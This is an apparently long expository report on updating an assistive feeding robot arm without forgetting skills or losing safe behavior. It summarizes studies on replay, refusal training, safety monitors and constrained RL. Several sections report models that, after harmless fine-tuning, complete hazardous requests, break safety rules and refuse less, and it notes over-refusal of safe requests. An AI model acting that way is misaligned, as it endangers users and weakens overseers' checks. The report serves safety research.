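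| Broad stage | Office | Conference room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| The office only | 62.5% | 37.1% |
| All 101 scenes | 47.5% | 51.4% |

Broad practice in the office helped in the office and seems to have hurt in the conference room. Each number comes from only 35 to 40 attempts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The conference room's 8.5-point lead for the 101 scenes, for instance, amounts to three attempts. Ye and colleagues conclude that practice in the same room is the best preparation, but they tested that only for the office.

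On a real robot, the best office policy succeeded in 63.9% of 36 attempts at 12 of the tasks, close to its 66.7% on the same tasks in simulation. But fitting a policy to one room can make it worse in another. The policy's success rate in the office was 40.0% after the broad office stage alone, but only 15.0% after a personal stage in the conference room. If Ruth moves house or starts eating in a different room, her robot arm may need a scan of the new room.

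In simulation, a user can also change the policy by describing what they want. Boix-Granell and colleagues started with a simulated arm that tossed a cube into a cupboard, and asked for a version that kept the cube upright and placed it on a table. A language model turned the request into a way to score each attempt, and training adjusted the policy to raise its score. A person commented once after every five automatic rounds, for two comments in all, and the final policy succeeded 96.8% of the time. Ruth could manage two comments, but it would be harder to build a simulator that models mashed potato accurately, and harder still to model her mouth.

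### From laboratory tables to an occupied home

In 2023, researchers at New York University published Dobb-E, a system that learned a household task from about five minutes of demonstrations and 15 minutes of training. A person recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held grabber that had an iPhone attached, which requires a working hand. Dobb-E succeeded in 81% of attempts across 109 tasks in ten homes, which is better evidence about real homes than most newer work offers.

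The newer real-robot tests mostly took place on laboratory tables or in university rooms, with researchers setting up each attempt. They are good evidence that a few examples can teach an arm to handle a particular mug or can, and that careless training makes the policy fragile. The results probably carry over reasonably well to fetching and scooping, where the arm can't reach Ruth and can try again if it fails. But more things can change at once in a kitchen than did in these tests. The cloth, the light and the mug can all be different on the same afternoon, and there may be a cereal box in front of the camera.

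The tests are much weaker evidence about feeding. No robot in them brought anything to a person's mouth, and they measured only whether the task succeeded. The samples are also small. ExpReS-VLA succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. At that rate, it would fail about once a day at Ruth's meals, but the result is also compatible with a true success rate of 89%, which would mean more than six failures a day.

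## Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Suppose Ruth's robot arm has learned to scoop mashed potato, but now it spills from the cup it used to hold steady. The two tasks share weights, and training on potato changed some that the cup task depended on. This loss of earlier skills through training on new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. Ruth's arm may get many small updates over the years, and any of them could damage a skill that nobody is checking.

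### Why training on one task damages another

Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the current examples. If those examples show only potato, mistakes with the cup add nothing to the error, so nothing keeps the cup's weights in place. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use an approximation for the damage. In simplified form, it is

L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + ½ · Σₖ Fₖ · Δₖ²

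Fine-tuning does little harm to old skills if it mostly changes weights that have little effect on the error on old tasks, and a very large model has many such weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sensitivity of the old tasks along the direction in which new training moved the weights was 0.02 for a vision-language-action (VLA) model with 7 billion weights and 0.16 for a policy with 12 million.

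Corrections make especially risky training data because they cover only the moments when something went wrong. *RECALL* (2026) found that fine-tuning VLAs only on demonstrations of recovering from difficult situations caused severe forgetting. Mixing in the old data preserved the other skills and still improved the weak ones.

### Measuring the loss

Backward transfer is the average change in the scores on earlier tasks after later training:

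BWT = (1/(K − 1)) · Σⱼ (c_K,ⱼ − cⱼ,ⱼ), for j from 1 to K − 1

K is the number of tasks, cⱼ,ⱼ is the score on task j just after the policy learned it, and c_K,ⱼ is the score on the same task after the last round of training. Suppose Ruth's arm learns three tasks in order:

| Task | Score when learned | Score at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the cup | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| Scooping yogurt | 85 | 80 | −5 |
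| Scooping potato | 90 | 90 | not counted |

Backward transfer is (−30 − 5) / 2 = −17.5. The last task doesn't count because no later training could have damaged it.

The average doesn't show that the cup accounts for most of the loss. A policy that never learned much can also get a good result, since a task that scores 20 both when learned and at the end has a change of zero. The final score for each task is therefore important as well.

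### Four remedies

Experience replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training, so that training again penalizes mistakes on those tasks. Each step uses a batch from the stored examples with probability f and from the new task otherwise. With f = 0.2, a run with 4,000 steps on the new task also includes about 1,000 steps on old examples, for a total of about 5,000.

Weight penalties don't need old examples during the new training. The usual method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), measures how important each weight is to the old tasks and adds a cost for moving it:

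L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σₖ Fₖ · (θₖ − θₖ,old)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing a weight of importance 10 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as changing a weight of importance 0.1 by 1. However, the importance values F describe the old tasks only near the old weights, and a strong penalty also makes the new task harder to learn.

Training a separate adapter for each task leaves the shared weights unchanged, so the policy for an old task behaves exactly as before if the system loads the right adapter. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, this method caused no forgetting and finished within 2 percentage points of the best sequential method. However, practice on one task can't improve another, and the system has to choose the right adapter. If Ruth asks for a drink and the system loads the soup adapter, the robot can fail even though it hasn't forgotten how to bring a drink.

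On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy on its own attempts, using rewards to make the actions from successful attempts more likely. This mostly changes how often the policy does things it already does, whereas imitation pushes it toward the demonstrated action, however unlikely that action was before. For example, RL can make the arm approach from the left more often only if it sometimes does so already.

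### Simulated tasks and real arms

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two VLAs on sets of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop and kitchen chores. The table shows how many percentage points the models' success rate on earlier tasks fell, averaged over all later stages of training. A negative number means the rate rose.

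| Model | Set of tasks | No protection | Weight penalties | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Different objects | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Different objects | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| π0 | Longer, more varied tasks | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Longer, more varied tasks | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

Replay used 1,000 stored moments per task, about 15% to 20% of the data. Under the same conditions, small policies without robot pretraining lost 13 to 25 points on average across four sets of tasks. GR00T forgot this much without replay even though its image and language parts stayed frozen, so freezing those parts isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

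Liu and colleagues found that with 100 stored moments per task, π0 lost 12 points and GR00T lost 18, averaged over three sets of tasks. With ten moments, they lost 58 and 75. These averages don't support the paper's claim that storing just 2% of the data often brings forgetting to zero.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on real robot arms. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of π0.5 on five single-arm tasks in sequence: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. They did the same with five two-arm tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

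| Training | Single-arm average | Backward transfer | Two-arm average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| All five tasks at once | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| In sequence, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| In sequence, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

Without replay, the arm's score for hanging up the cup fell to zero. With replay, its average score was higher than that of five separate policies, but most of that lead comes from the towel task, where the replay version scored 96 and the separate policy scored 52. The results also come from one training seed, so the lead over separate policies is less certain than the difference between training with and without replay.

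### Objections to the simulated tests

Zhu and colleagues argue that studies in simulation underestimate forgetting. The benchmark tasks are too similar to one another and often appear in the data used to pretrain VLAs. A model that seems to have retained a task from its recent training may only be using what it learned in pretraining.

They also object to how simulated studies scale actions. A policy usually outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, and software converts them into movements using the range of movements in the training data. If that range is −2 to 2 centimeters per step, an output of 0.5 moves the spoon 1 centimeter. If someone adds a task with long reaches and recalculates the range as −6 to 6, the same output moves the spoon 3 centimeters, even though the policy's weights haven't changed. Simulated studies avoid this by calculating one range from all the tasks before training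 starts. Nobody can do that in a home, because it requires data from tasks the user hasn't asked for yet.

The scaling objection is the stronger of the two. Overlap with robot pretraining data can't explain all of the simulated results, because Liu and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that had no robot pretraining, and with replay it lost only 1.6 points. Forgetting was still visible in simulation, where models with no protection against it lost 56 to 76 points. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that fine-tuning in sequence destroys old skills unless the training includes old examples.

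On the real arms, keeping the range from the first task worked better than changing it for each task. But the first task may not include every movement the arm will need. In a follow-up, *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight varied movements by remote control before any task training, calculated the range from those and never changed it. This performed best of the five scaling methods they compared on real arms. Ruth's installer could do the same on the first day, covering every height and direction the arm is likely to need. A much wider range would leave only a tiny part of the scale for small movements near her mouth.

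### How much to store and how often to replay it

Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the store, which is divided equally among the old tasks. The middle column comes from applying their rule to the 500 demonstrations they had for each single-arm task.

| Size of the store, as a share of one task's demonstrations | Demonstrations left per old task by the fifth task | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
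| 0.2% | 1 | −8.95 |
| 2% | 2 | +0.25 |
| 20% | 25 | +1.50 |

How often training replayed stored data mattered more. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of steps were replay, −8.75 at 10%, +1.50 at 20% and +8.68 at 50%. But at 50%, the policy learned new tasks less well. That may explain part of the +8.68, because a task that starts with a low score has more room to improve later.

Other studies suggest that two demonstrations per task, though they would be easy to store, are too few. In simulations reported in *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), replaying one stored demonstration per task left average success on old tasks at 43% after five tasks, compared with 1% for unprotected training and 4% for weight penalties. Training on all the tasks together reached 98%.

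Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Expert Replay* that a small store of data from earlier tasks can fail because replaying it trains the old response only in the stored situations. They taught a simulated robot to put a bowl on a stove and then on a cabinet, keeping 100 camera frames from the first task. When they asked for the stove again, the robot put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 of 50 attempts in one training run and 49 of 50 in another. Replaying the same frames more often didn't solve the problem.

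A real robot arm also got worse at an old task after learning new ones. It first learned to put an orange on a cutting board, then to move slices of starfruit, then to put an orange in a bowl. Success at the first task fell from 90% to 20%, and in 12 of 20 attempts the arm took the orange toward the bowl instead.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the policy from before the update. During training, they pair images from the new task with old instructions, and penalize any difference between the new policy's response and the frozen copy's:

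L = L_replay + α · d(new response, old response)

Here d is the size of the difference and α sets how much it counts. With the same 100 frames, final success on the first orange task was 95%, and average success over all three tasks rose from 60% to 91.7%. The method also preserves the old policy's mistakes. On a harder set of simulated kitchen tasks, it raised average success only from 23.6% to 32.0%.

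The orange tasks involved the same object and different destinations, while most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks used different objects, which probably made them easier to tell apart. Feeding is more like the orange tasks, because the cup, the tray and Ruth's face are in view whether she asks for a drink or asks the arm to put the cup down. If the carer teaches the arm a new way to put the cup down, a request for a drink could start to trigger that movement instead.

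### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared language and robot models trained on a new task with either RL or imitation. When the models had learned the task about equally well, those trained with RL had kept their earlier abilities better. They attribute this to RL changing the policy less, as measured by KL divergence, which grows when the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took.

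The strongest evidence from robot policies comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained VLAs on simulated tasks in sequence, using on-policy RL and a low-rank adapter, without replay. The policy lost 0.3 points on the first set of tasks and 1.0 on the second, and gained 2.4 on the third. The low forgetting depended on the whole combination. On the first set, replacing RL with imitation raised the loss to 78.7 points, and training all the weights instead of an adapter raised it to 40.9. Zhu and colleagues' objection about action scaling also applies to this study.

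*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) provides counter-evidence. It uses five recent tasks that were less likely to have appeared in the model's pretraining data, such as answering questions about medical images and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for one of the tested models.

| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
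|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| RL (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| RL (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| RL with their protection | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Ordinary RL caused less forgetting than imitation, but the models still lost 11 to 14 points. Luo and colleagues point out that RL methods often use data from the new task to measure drift from the old policy, while forgetting depends on drift in the old tasks. Their method penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier training, and needs no old examples. The study tested vision-language models that answer questions, so it doesn't show how much a robot policy would forget.

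Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the explanation that imitation itself causes the forgetting. In one of their language-model tests, imitation with smaller training steps and smaller batches did only 1 point worse on the new task and kept 9 points more of the earlier abilities. Much of the forgetting that others blamed on imitation may therefore have come from aggressive training settings. It's unclear whether gentler settings would close the much larger gap in Hu and colleagues' robot experiments.

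RL with an adapter probably causes less forgetting than ordinary imitation, but old skills still need checking. The method is also hard to use for feeding, because the 50,000 training attempts that Hu and colleagues mention would take Ruth more than two years at 60 approaches a day.

### Choosing what to protect in Ruth's home

Replay is the best-supported starting point, with about 20% of training steps on old examples. The robot should store complete, successful attempts at every skill, in different light and with different foods, and extra examples of requests that look alike but have different goals, such as "drink" and "put it down". Storing 25 examples of each of 20 skills would take about 4.4 gigabytes, based on the 35 gigabytes taken up by Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations, so storage space is no reason to keep only two of each. Privacy is a better reason to limit the number,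 since many of the images would show Ruth eating.

The examples should be chosen by skill rather than drawn at random from the arm's daily log. If Ruth uses the arm about 1,800 times a month for food and drink and once to bring her the phone when the signal on her usual device drops, a random sample would almost never include the phone. Giving each of 20 skills an equal share would raise it to 5% of the store. Fragile skills may need more than an equal share. When Zhu and colleagues alternated single-arm and two-arm tasks, the two-arm skills deteriorated under equal replay. They raised replay from 20% to 30% of steps and drew two-arm examples twice as often, and backward transfer over all ten tasks ended at −2.7. Someone also has to test rare skills after each update, because Ruth might go weeks without discovering that one is missing.

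Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing between versions either by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities, or by limiting the loss of old abilities and taking the largest gain within that limit. The limit suits Ruth better. She would be right to refuse an update that improves potato by 10 points but makes drinking 8 points worse, even though its total is positive.

If the maker cannot share the base policy's training data, the installer can have the delivered policy perform each of its skills in Ruth's kitchen before the first update and store the successful attempts. This covers only the skills that someone thinks to record. Keeping a frozen copy of the base policy would also allow Chen and colleagues' method, though they tested it only together with some stored examples. The maker could also calculate the importance of each weight and supply those numbers, without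 the data, for use in penalties. Penalties did little on their own in the robot studies, but adding them to replay raised final success from 52.7% to 65.9% in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

Another option is to average the weights of the old and new policies, which *SAMBAR* (2026) describes as a way to recover earlier abilities without old data. However, this can weaken the new skill. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, a method of this kind reached 66.0% average success, compared with 81.2% without weight averaging. Separate adapters avoid this problem, so they are a good choice for a skill as important as drinking, provided the system selects them reliably.

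### When a lost skill comes back

A policy may quickly relearn a skill it seems to have lost. When Liu and colleagues retrained π0 on simulated tasks it had forgotten, it regained its earlier peak performance after 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small policy without robot pretraining needed between 33% and 187%. π0's weights evidently still held some of what it had learned. But Liu and colleagues used each task's full dataset for retraining, so the result doesn't show that two or three saved examples would be enough.

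Ruth is better off if the arm keeps a skill than if it loses and relearns it. If the arm stops holding the cup properly after the morning carer leaves, she may have nothing to drink until the evening, however short the retraining is. The relearned movement may also succeed as often as the old one but bring the cup in faster or tilt it earlier, so it needs the same tests as a new skill before the arm uses it near her face.

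## Finding and preventing loss of safe behavior after an update

Safety drift is the weakening of previously safe behavior by updates meant to change something else. After an update, Ruth's robot arm may still bring her the cup every time, but move faster than before or carry hot tea across her lap, and the log will still record a success. Safety drift is harder to notice than a lost skill, such as holding the cup without spilling, because the arm may seem fine until Ruth has a spasm and the lost safety margin matters.

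### How safe habits disappear

A policy may lose a safe behavior because the new training data doesn't include it. Suppose the people who demonstrated feeding for the base policy slowed the spoon to 5 centimeters a second near a volunteer's face. To teach a new spoon angle, an installer records 20 approaches to Ruth's empty wheelchair at a steady 8 centimeters a second. Training pulls the policy toward that speed as well as the new angle. At 8 centimeters a second, the spoon travels 3.2 centimeters during a 0.4-second action chunk instead of 2. A carer teaching the arm to fetch tea might also demonstrate the shortest path, over Ruth's lap, when the original path went around it.

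Success scores don't usually include force or distance, so training and testing can both miss a change in either. *SmoothVLA* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning often produces jerky movements when it rewards only finishing the task. *ForceLDM* (2026) does include force, counting an attempt at a task such as plugging in a USB stick as a success only if the contact force stays below 25 newtons. That limit is reasonable for a plug, but the Washington feeding robot stops at 1 newton when it is near a face.

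Small changes also add up. If each update brings the spoon 3 millimeters closer to Ruth's face, and the maker's check allows a change of 5 millimeters from the previous version, every update passes. After ten updates, a 7-centimeter gap has shrunk to 4 centimeters.

### Movement, refusal and stopping

Each kind of safe behavior needs its own measurements, because an arm that refuses to pour cleaning fluid into a cup can still hit a user's teeth with a fork.

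| Kind of safety | Example in Ruth's home | How an update could weaken it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the arm moves | The spoon slows down and stops short of her lips | The new recordings are faster or closer | Speed, force, smallest gap, path of a hot cup |
| Which instructions it refuses | It won't put a phone on a hot stove | It gets better at placing objects anywhere | Hazardous requests it starts or completes, next to similar harmless ones |
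| When it stops or asks | It waits while her mouth is closed | Nobody had to wait in the new recordings | Staged pauses and unclear requests it handles correctly |

Research covers the first two much better than the third.

### Finishing the task while breaking the rules

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured how often policies break safety rules on the way to finishing a task. Their 200 simulated household tasks include taking an object from among crowded tableware and putting a lid on a container before carrying it. A program checks the rules at every step, using the simulator's own record of positions and contacts. A rule about order has the form

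(container not lifted) W (lid on)

where W stands for "weak until": the first condition must hold until the second becomes true, or for the whole attempt if it never does. A rule that the spoon stays back until Ruth opens her mouth could take the same form.

In one study, four VLAs fine-tuned on demonstrations that finished the task without breaking any rule still broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful attempts. Success rates don't measure these violations. π0 and π0.5 both succeeded about 32% of the time, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of all attempts and π0.5 in 17.5%.

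An arm that never moves obeys every rule of this kind. Before fine-tuning, the policies broke no rule in 78–83% of attempts, but they finished at most 1.8% of the tasks. Between half and four-fifths of their apparent safety came from attempts in which the arm never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate in two:

violation rate = share of attempts in which the arm touches a relevant object × violation rate in those attempts

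For π0.5, fine-tuning raised the approach rate from 41% to 84% and lowered the rate of rule-breaking per approach from 54% to 21%, so the overall rate of rule-breaking fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. For π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%, although the arm broke rules less often per approach. If Ruth's arm has more incidents after an update, the maker needs to know whether it also made more approaches.

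These results show that a success score would not reveal drift if it occurred. They aren't evidence of drift themselves, because fine-tuning on safe demonstrations made the policies safer once they acted. Failed attempts are also worth checking, because on the two sets of tasks in *SafeManip* (2026), policies were about 1.7 to 7 times as likely to break a rule, per opportunity, in failed attempts as in successful ones.

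Simulation may not reliably predict how often safety violations will happen on a real arm. In 12 matched comparisons of Peng and colleagues' policies, each with 30 simulated and 30 real attempts, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success but 0.09 for violations. The same kinds of accident, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, happened in both, but at different rates.

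### Hazardous instructions

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmless task with a hazardous one that needs nearly the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one task and on a stovetop in the other. The researchers fine-tuned π0 only on harmless tasks, then tested five hazardous instructions on a real arm, 100 times each. They used safe stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for a baby.

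They also trained a second version on an equal number of refusal examples, in which the arm approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position before it gets close to causing harm.

| Real-arm task | Harmless version, safe tasks only | Hazardous version, safe tasks only | Harmless version, with refusals | Hazardous version, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
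| Inserting into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The 39.6% is evidence that competence carries over to hazardous requests, but not that the arm lost an earlier habit of refusing them. In simulation, early versions of four policies rarely completed either hazardous or harmless tasks, and both completion rates rose with training. The practical result for Ruth's arm is similar to losing a habit of refusal, because an update that makes it better at placing cups on the counter may also make it better at placing them on a lit stove.

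A policy can also have a low completion rate because it is clumsy. In the simulated outlet task, two policies completed the hazardous version at similar rates, 34% and 36%, but the policy with the 34% rate reached the critical point in 62% of attempts, compared with 46% for the other. Tests on Ruth's robot arm should therefore record how far it gets before it stops.

The drop to 0.4% is a strong result, but the refusal examples came from the same kind of paired scenarios as the tests, so it doesn't show how the arm would treat an unfamiliar hazard. In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of hazardous tasks after refusal training. Most of the remaining failures were in pairs that looked and sounded alike, such as handing things to a baby. Many hazards in Ruth's home would be like this. A cup of tea might be too hot at first and safe after ten minutes, or safe for her husband but too thin for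 her to swallow.

### What language models suggest about robot arms

Language models do lose earlier safety training. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained several on harmless examples of using websites. After training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 22% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2%, and 62% of harmful tasks, up from 24%. Its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. The drop in refusals accounts for at most 24 points of the 38-point rise in harmful completions, so some of the rise must come from greater competence. Two other models refused slightly more often after training, yet their harmful completions at least doubled.

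How much safe behavior a model loses depends on what it learns. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. It complied with 66% of harmful requests after training on math problems, but only 6% after learning to classify film reviews. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning also made newer models more harmful, including one with 32 billion weights.

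A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, which developers then train to imitate robot demonstrations. This training is a large fine-tuning run on harmless data, so the arm may have little refusal behavior left to lose by the time it is delivered. Refusals also transfer poorly between kinds of output. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78% of harmful requests when answering in words, but only 9.7% when pointing out something in an image. There is little reason to expect refusals to transfer better to motor commands.

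Text-only tests can miss damage for the same reason. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned a small model on racist descriptions of faces, then asked it about unrelated subjects. With their smallest adapter, it scored 1 out of 100 for harmful answers to text questions and 39 for questions with images. The training data was deliberately harmful, unlike anything a carer would record, so these scores don't predict what happens after teaching an arm to scoop. But the gap between them is a good reason to test Ruth's robot arm by having it move instead of asking it typed questions.

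Researchers have seen forgetting on real robot arms, which is better evidence about movement than the results above, since none of those measure how fast a spoon moves. Slowing down near a face is a learned skill, so training that leaves it out can presumably damage it, as it can other skills. Nobody seems to have measured how an assistive arm's speed, force or distance changes over a series of home updates.

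### Safety examples in every update

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into each update. Alssum and colleagues added stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. They also penalized the model when its outputs on those examples differed from the safe model's original outputs, much like the frozen-copy method for keeping old skills. After the math training, the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests instead of 66%, and its math score fell from 24.8% to 22%. Penalizing changes to important weights, without stored examples, left compliance at 44.8%.

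That was a single update, but in *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a similar model five times, on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. The table shows a combined score for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding bias.

| After | No protection | 10% safety examples | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| 1 update | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
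| 2 updates | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| 3 updates | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| 4 updates | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| 5 updates | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

By the third update, the unprotected model's average score on the new subjects had risen from 38.2 to 62.7, so anyone who watched only that score would have thought the updates were going well.

Safety examples did much less here than in the single update, even at 10%. The tests differ too much to say exactly why, but one likely reason is that Guo and colleagues mixed in the examples without also holding the model to its original outputs. SafeAnchor adds more protection by estimating which directions of change in the adapter matter most to safe answers and removing most of the movement in those directions from each training step. It also penalizes changes in the model's responses to safety examples, and retrains on those examples if refusals fall too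 far.

For Ruth's arm, the store should include slow approaches to her face, hot cups carried around her lap, and occasions when her mouth stayed closed and the arm waited. The maker could save the original policy's movements in those situations and train each new version to stay close to them. More examples of successful meals wouldn't be a substitute. When Peng and colleagues increased safe demonstrations from 8 to 40 per task, π0.5 still almost never finished the cabinet tasks safely. Stating the rule in the instruction was also unreliable. Among attempts in which π0.5 acted, it raised the share without violations from 61% to 74% on a jar task but lowered it from 70% to 62% on a stacking task.

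Too many refusals would also harm Ruth, who depends on the arm for water. In a version of Alssum and colleagues' experiment where a tenth of the new data was harmful, their method raised refusals of safe requests from 1.3% to 14.4%. Those requests were chosen because they resembled harmful ones, so refusals of ordinary requests should be less common. Even so, the test set for each update needs many ordinary requests for a drink.

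### Training on physical limits

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, train a finished policy to respect physical limits without any new demonstrations. The policy makes its own attempts, and a formula gives each action a cost, for example for poking an object with the gripper. Training then moves the policy toward

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(−λ · c(s, a))

where c is the cost of action *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose the old policy is equally likely to stop the spoon 7 centimeters or 4 centimeters from Ruth's face, and the closer stop costs 1. With λ = 2, the chance of the closer stop falls from 50% to 12%. With λ = 5, it falls to 0.7%, which at 60 approaches a day is still about once every two and a half days.

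Setting λ very high from the start isn't a solution. When Wu and colleagues imposed the limits at full strength immediately, the policy drifted into unfamiliar situations and lost its ability to do the task. They got better results by tightening the limits in steps. Across seven simulated two-armed tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 56% to 81%, and the share of attempts within all the limits rose from 37% to 62%. Safety and success also improved on four real-robot tasks, including pouring water and moving an egg.

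That is a large improvement, but 38% of the simulated attempts still broke a limit. The method also covers only geometry and motion so far, so it could handle a minimum gap or a path around Ruth's lap, but not how hard a fork presses on her lip. Training requires the positions of the relevant objects, which for feeding would include Ruth's head.

### Safety components outside the policy

A separate component can enforce a limit even if the policy no longer stays within it. The maker can keep the force stop, the speed limit near the face and the check for an open mouth in software that home updates never change. Such filters raise further problems when the robot is still experimenting, but for ordinary updates the main requirement is that new training data can't alter them.

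Judging whether an instruction is safe is harder than checking speed. Chen and colleagues had a separate vision-language model watch the scene and hold the arm still if the task looked hazardous. It caught every electrical and fire hazard and 93% of hazards to people, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables. It also raised false alarms on 22% of the harmless tasks in the hazards-to-people category. Such a model would be useful alongside refusal training, since the two had different weaknesses.

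A frozen component may stop working well if the policy used with it changes. *VLA-Stem* (2026) keeps a large VLA frozen while training a small safety policy to adjust the VLA's movements, or wait, when something is in the way. If someone later updated the VLA, the safety policy would be adjusting movements it had never trained with, so the pair would need testing again.

The maker should also log how often each safety component overrides the policy. Suppose the speed limit slowed the robot on 1 in 200 approaches before an update and slows it on 1 in 10 afterward. Ruth may notice nothing, and the success rate may be the same, but the updated policy commands speeds above the limit much more often and now relies on the limit to keep the robot slow enough.

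### Comparing each version with the original

Guo and colleagues require every version to keep most of the original model's safety score:

S_k ≥ (1 − ε) · S₀

If a maker compared each updated policy only with the previous version and allowed a 5% loss each time, the score could fall to about 60% of the original after ten updates. If the maker compared each version with the original instead, any version scoring below 95% of the original would fail the check.

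The check detects losses only in the behavior it measures. SafeAnchor's check triggers retraining when the refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original, but the combined score in the table, which also covers truthfulness and bias, fell by 11% over five updates. Ruth's arm needs separate limits for speed, gap, force, refusals and waiting, because a better refusal rate doesn't make up for the fork moving faster.

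Comparing an updated policy with the previous version is still useful because it shows which update caused a change. The original version isn't always the right standard. If Ruth asks for the robot to move the spoon faster and an authorized person approves it, the maker should record the new speed as the reference for that measurement and leave the other references unchanged.

Measurements such as speed can reveal drift much sooner than counts of accidents. Suppose the spoon's final speed normally varies by about 1 centimeter a second from one approach to the next. The average over a day's 60 approaches is then accurate to about 0.13 centimeters a second, so an increase of half a centimeter a second would be noticeable after one day. The arm already records its speed, so Ruth would not need to do anything for this check.

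## Letting the robot learn by trial and error in an occupied home

The updates described so far train mostly on examples that people chose or approved. In reinforcement learning (RL), the arm learns from its own attempts and their rewards, such as 1 for a full spoon and 0 for anything else. Some attempts will go wrong, and in Ruth's home that could happen near her.

### What practice can find that demonstrations cannot

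Suppose the arm tilts the spoon by 30 degrees and fills it with mashed potato in 60% of attempts. More attempts at 30 degrees won't show what happens at 40, so the arm has to try 40, which might fill the spoon every time or tip the bowl into Ruth's lap. RL requires this kind of exploration because a reward gives information only about the action that earned it.

Reinforcement learning can find movements that nobody demonstrated. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot had to stack trays, put a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups. A person nudged it with a handheld controller during 8 to 10 attempts per task. The original policy succeeded in 12 of 36 test attempts, and a version trained to copy the nudges succeeded in 11. The nudges were sensible reactions to a problem, but copying them didn't reliably lead to success. A third version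 used the nudges only to learn when to experiment and in which directions, then practiced for a reward, and it succeeded in 27 attempts.

### Why a limit on average harm is not enough

Constrained RL gives each harmful event a cost and looks for a policy that will

maximize E[Σ rₜ], subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t of an attempt, E is the average over many attempts, and d is the limit.

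If a harmful event costs 1 and d is 0.002, a policy that harms someone in 0.2% of attempts satisfies the limit. Over 500 independent practice attempts, the chance of at least one harmful event is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Bringing that down to 1% would require a risk per attempt of about 1 in 50,000. Confirming with 95% confidence that the risk is this low would take about 150,000 attempts without harm, or nearly seven years of Ruth's meals.

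The risk on a particular day can also be far above the average. Suppose the risk of harming Ruth is 0.1% per attempt on 19 days out of 20, and 2.1% on the other day, when her spasms are severe. The average is still 0.2%, but 50 attempts on the bad day have a 65% chance of harming her.

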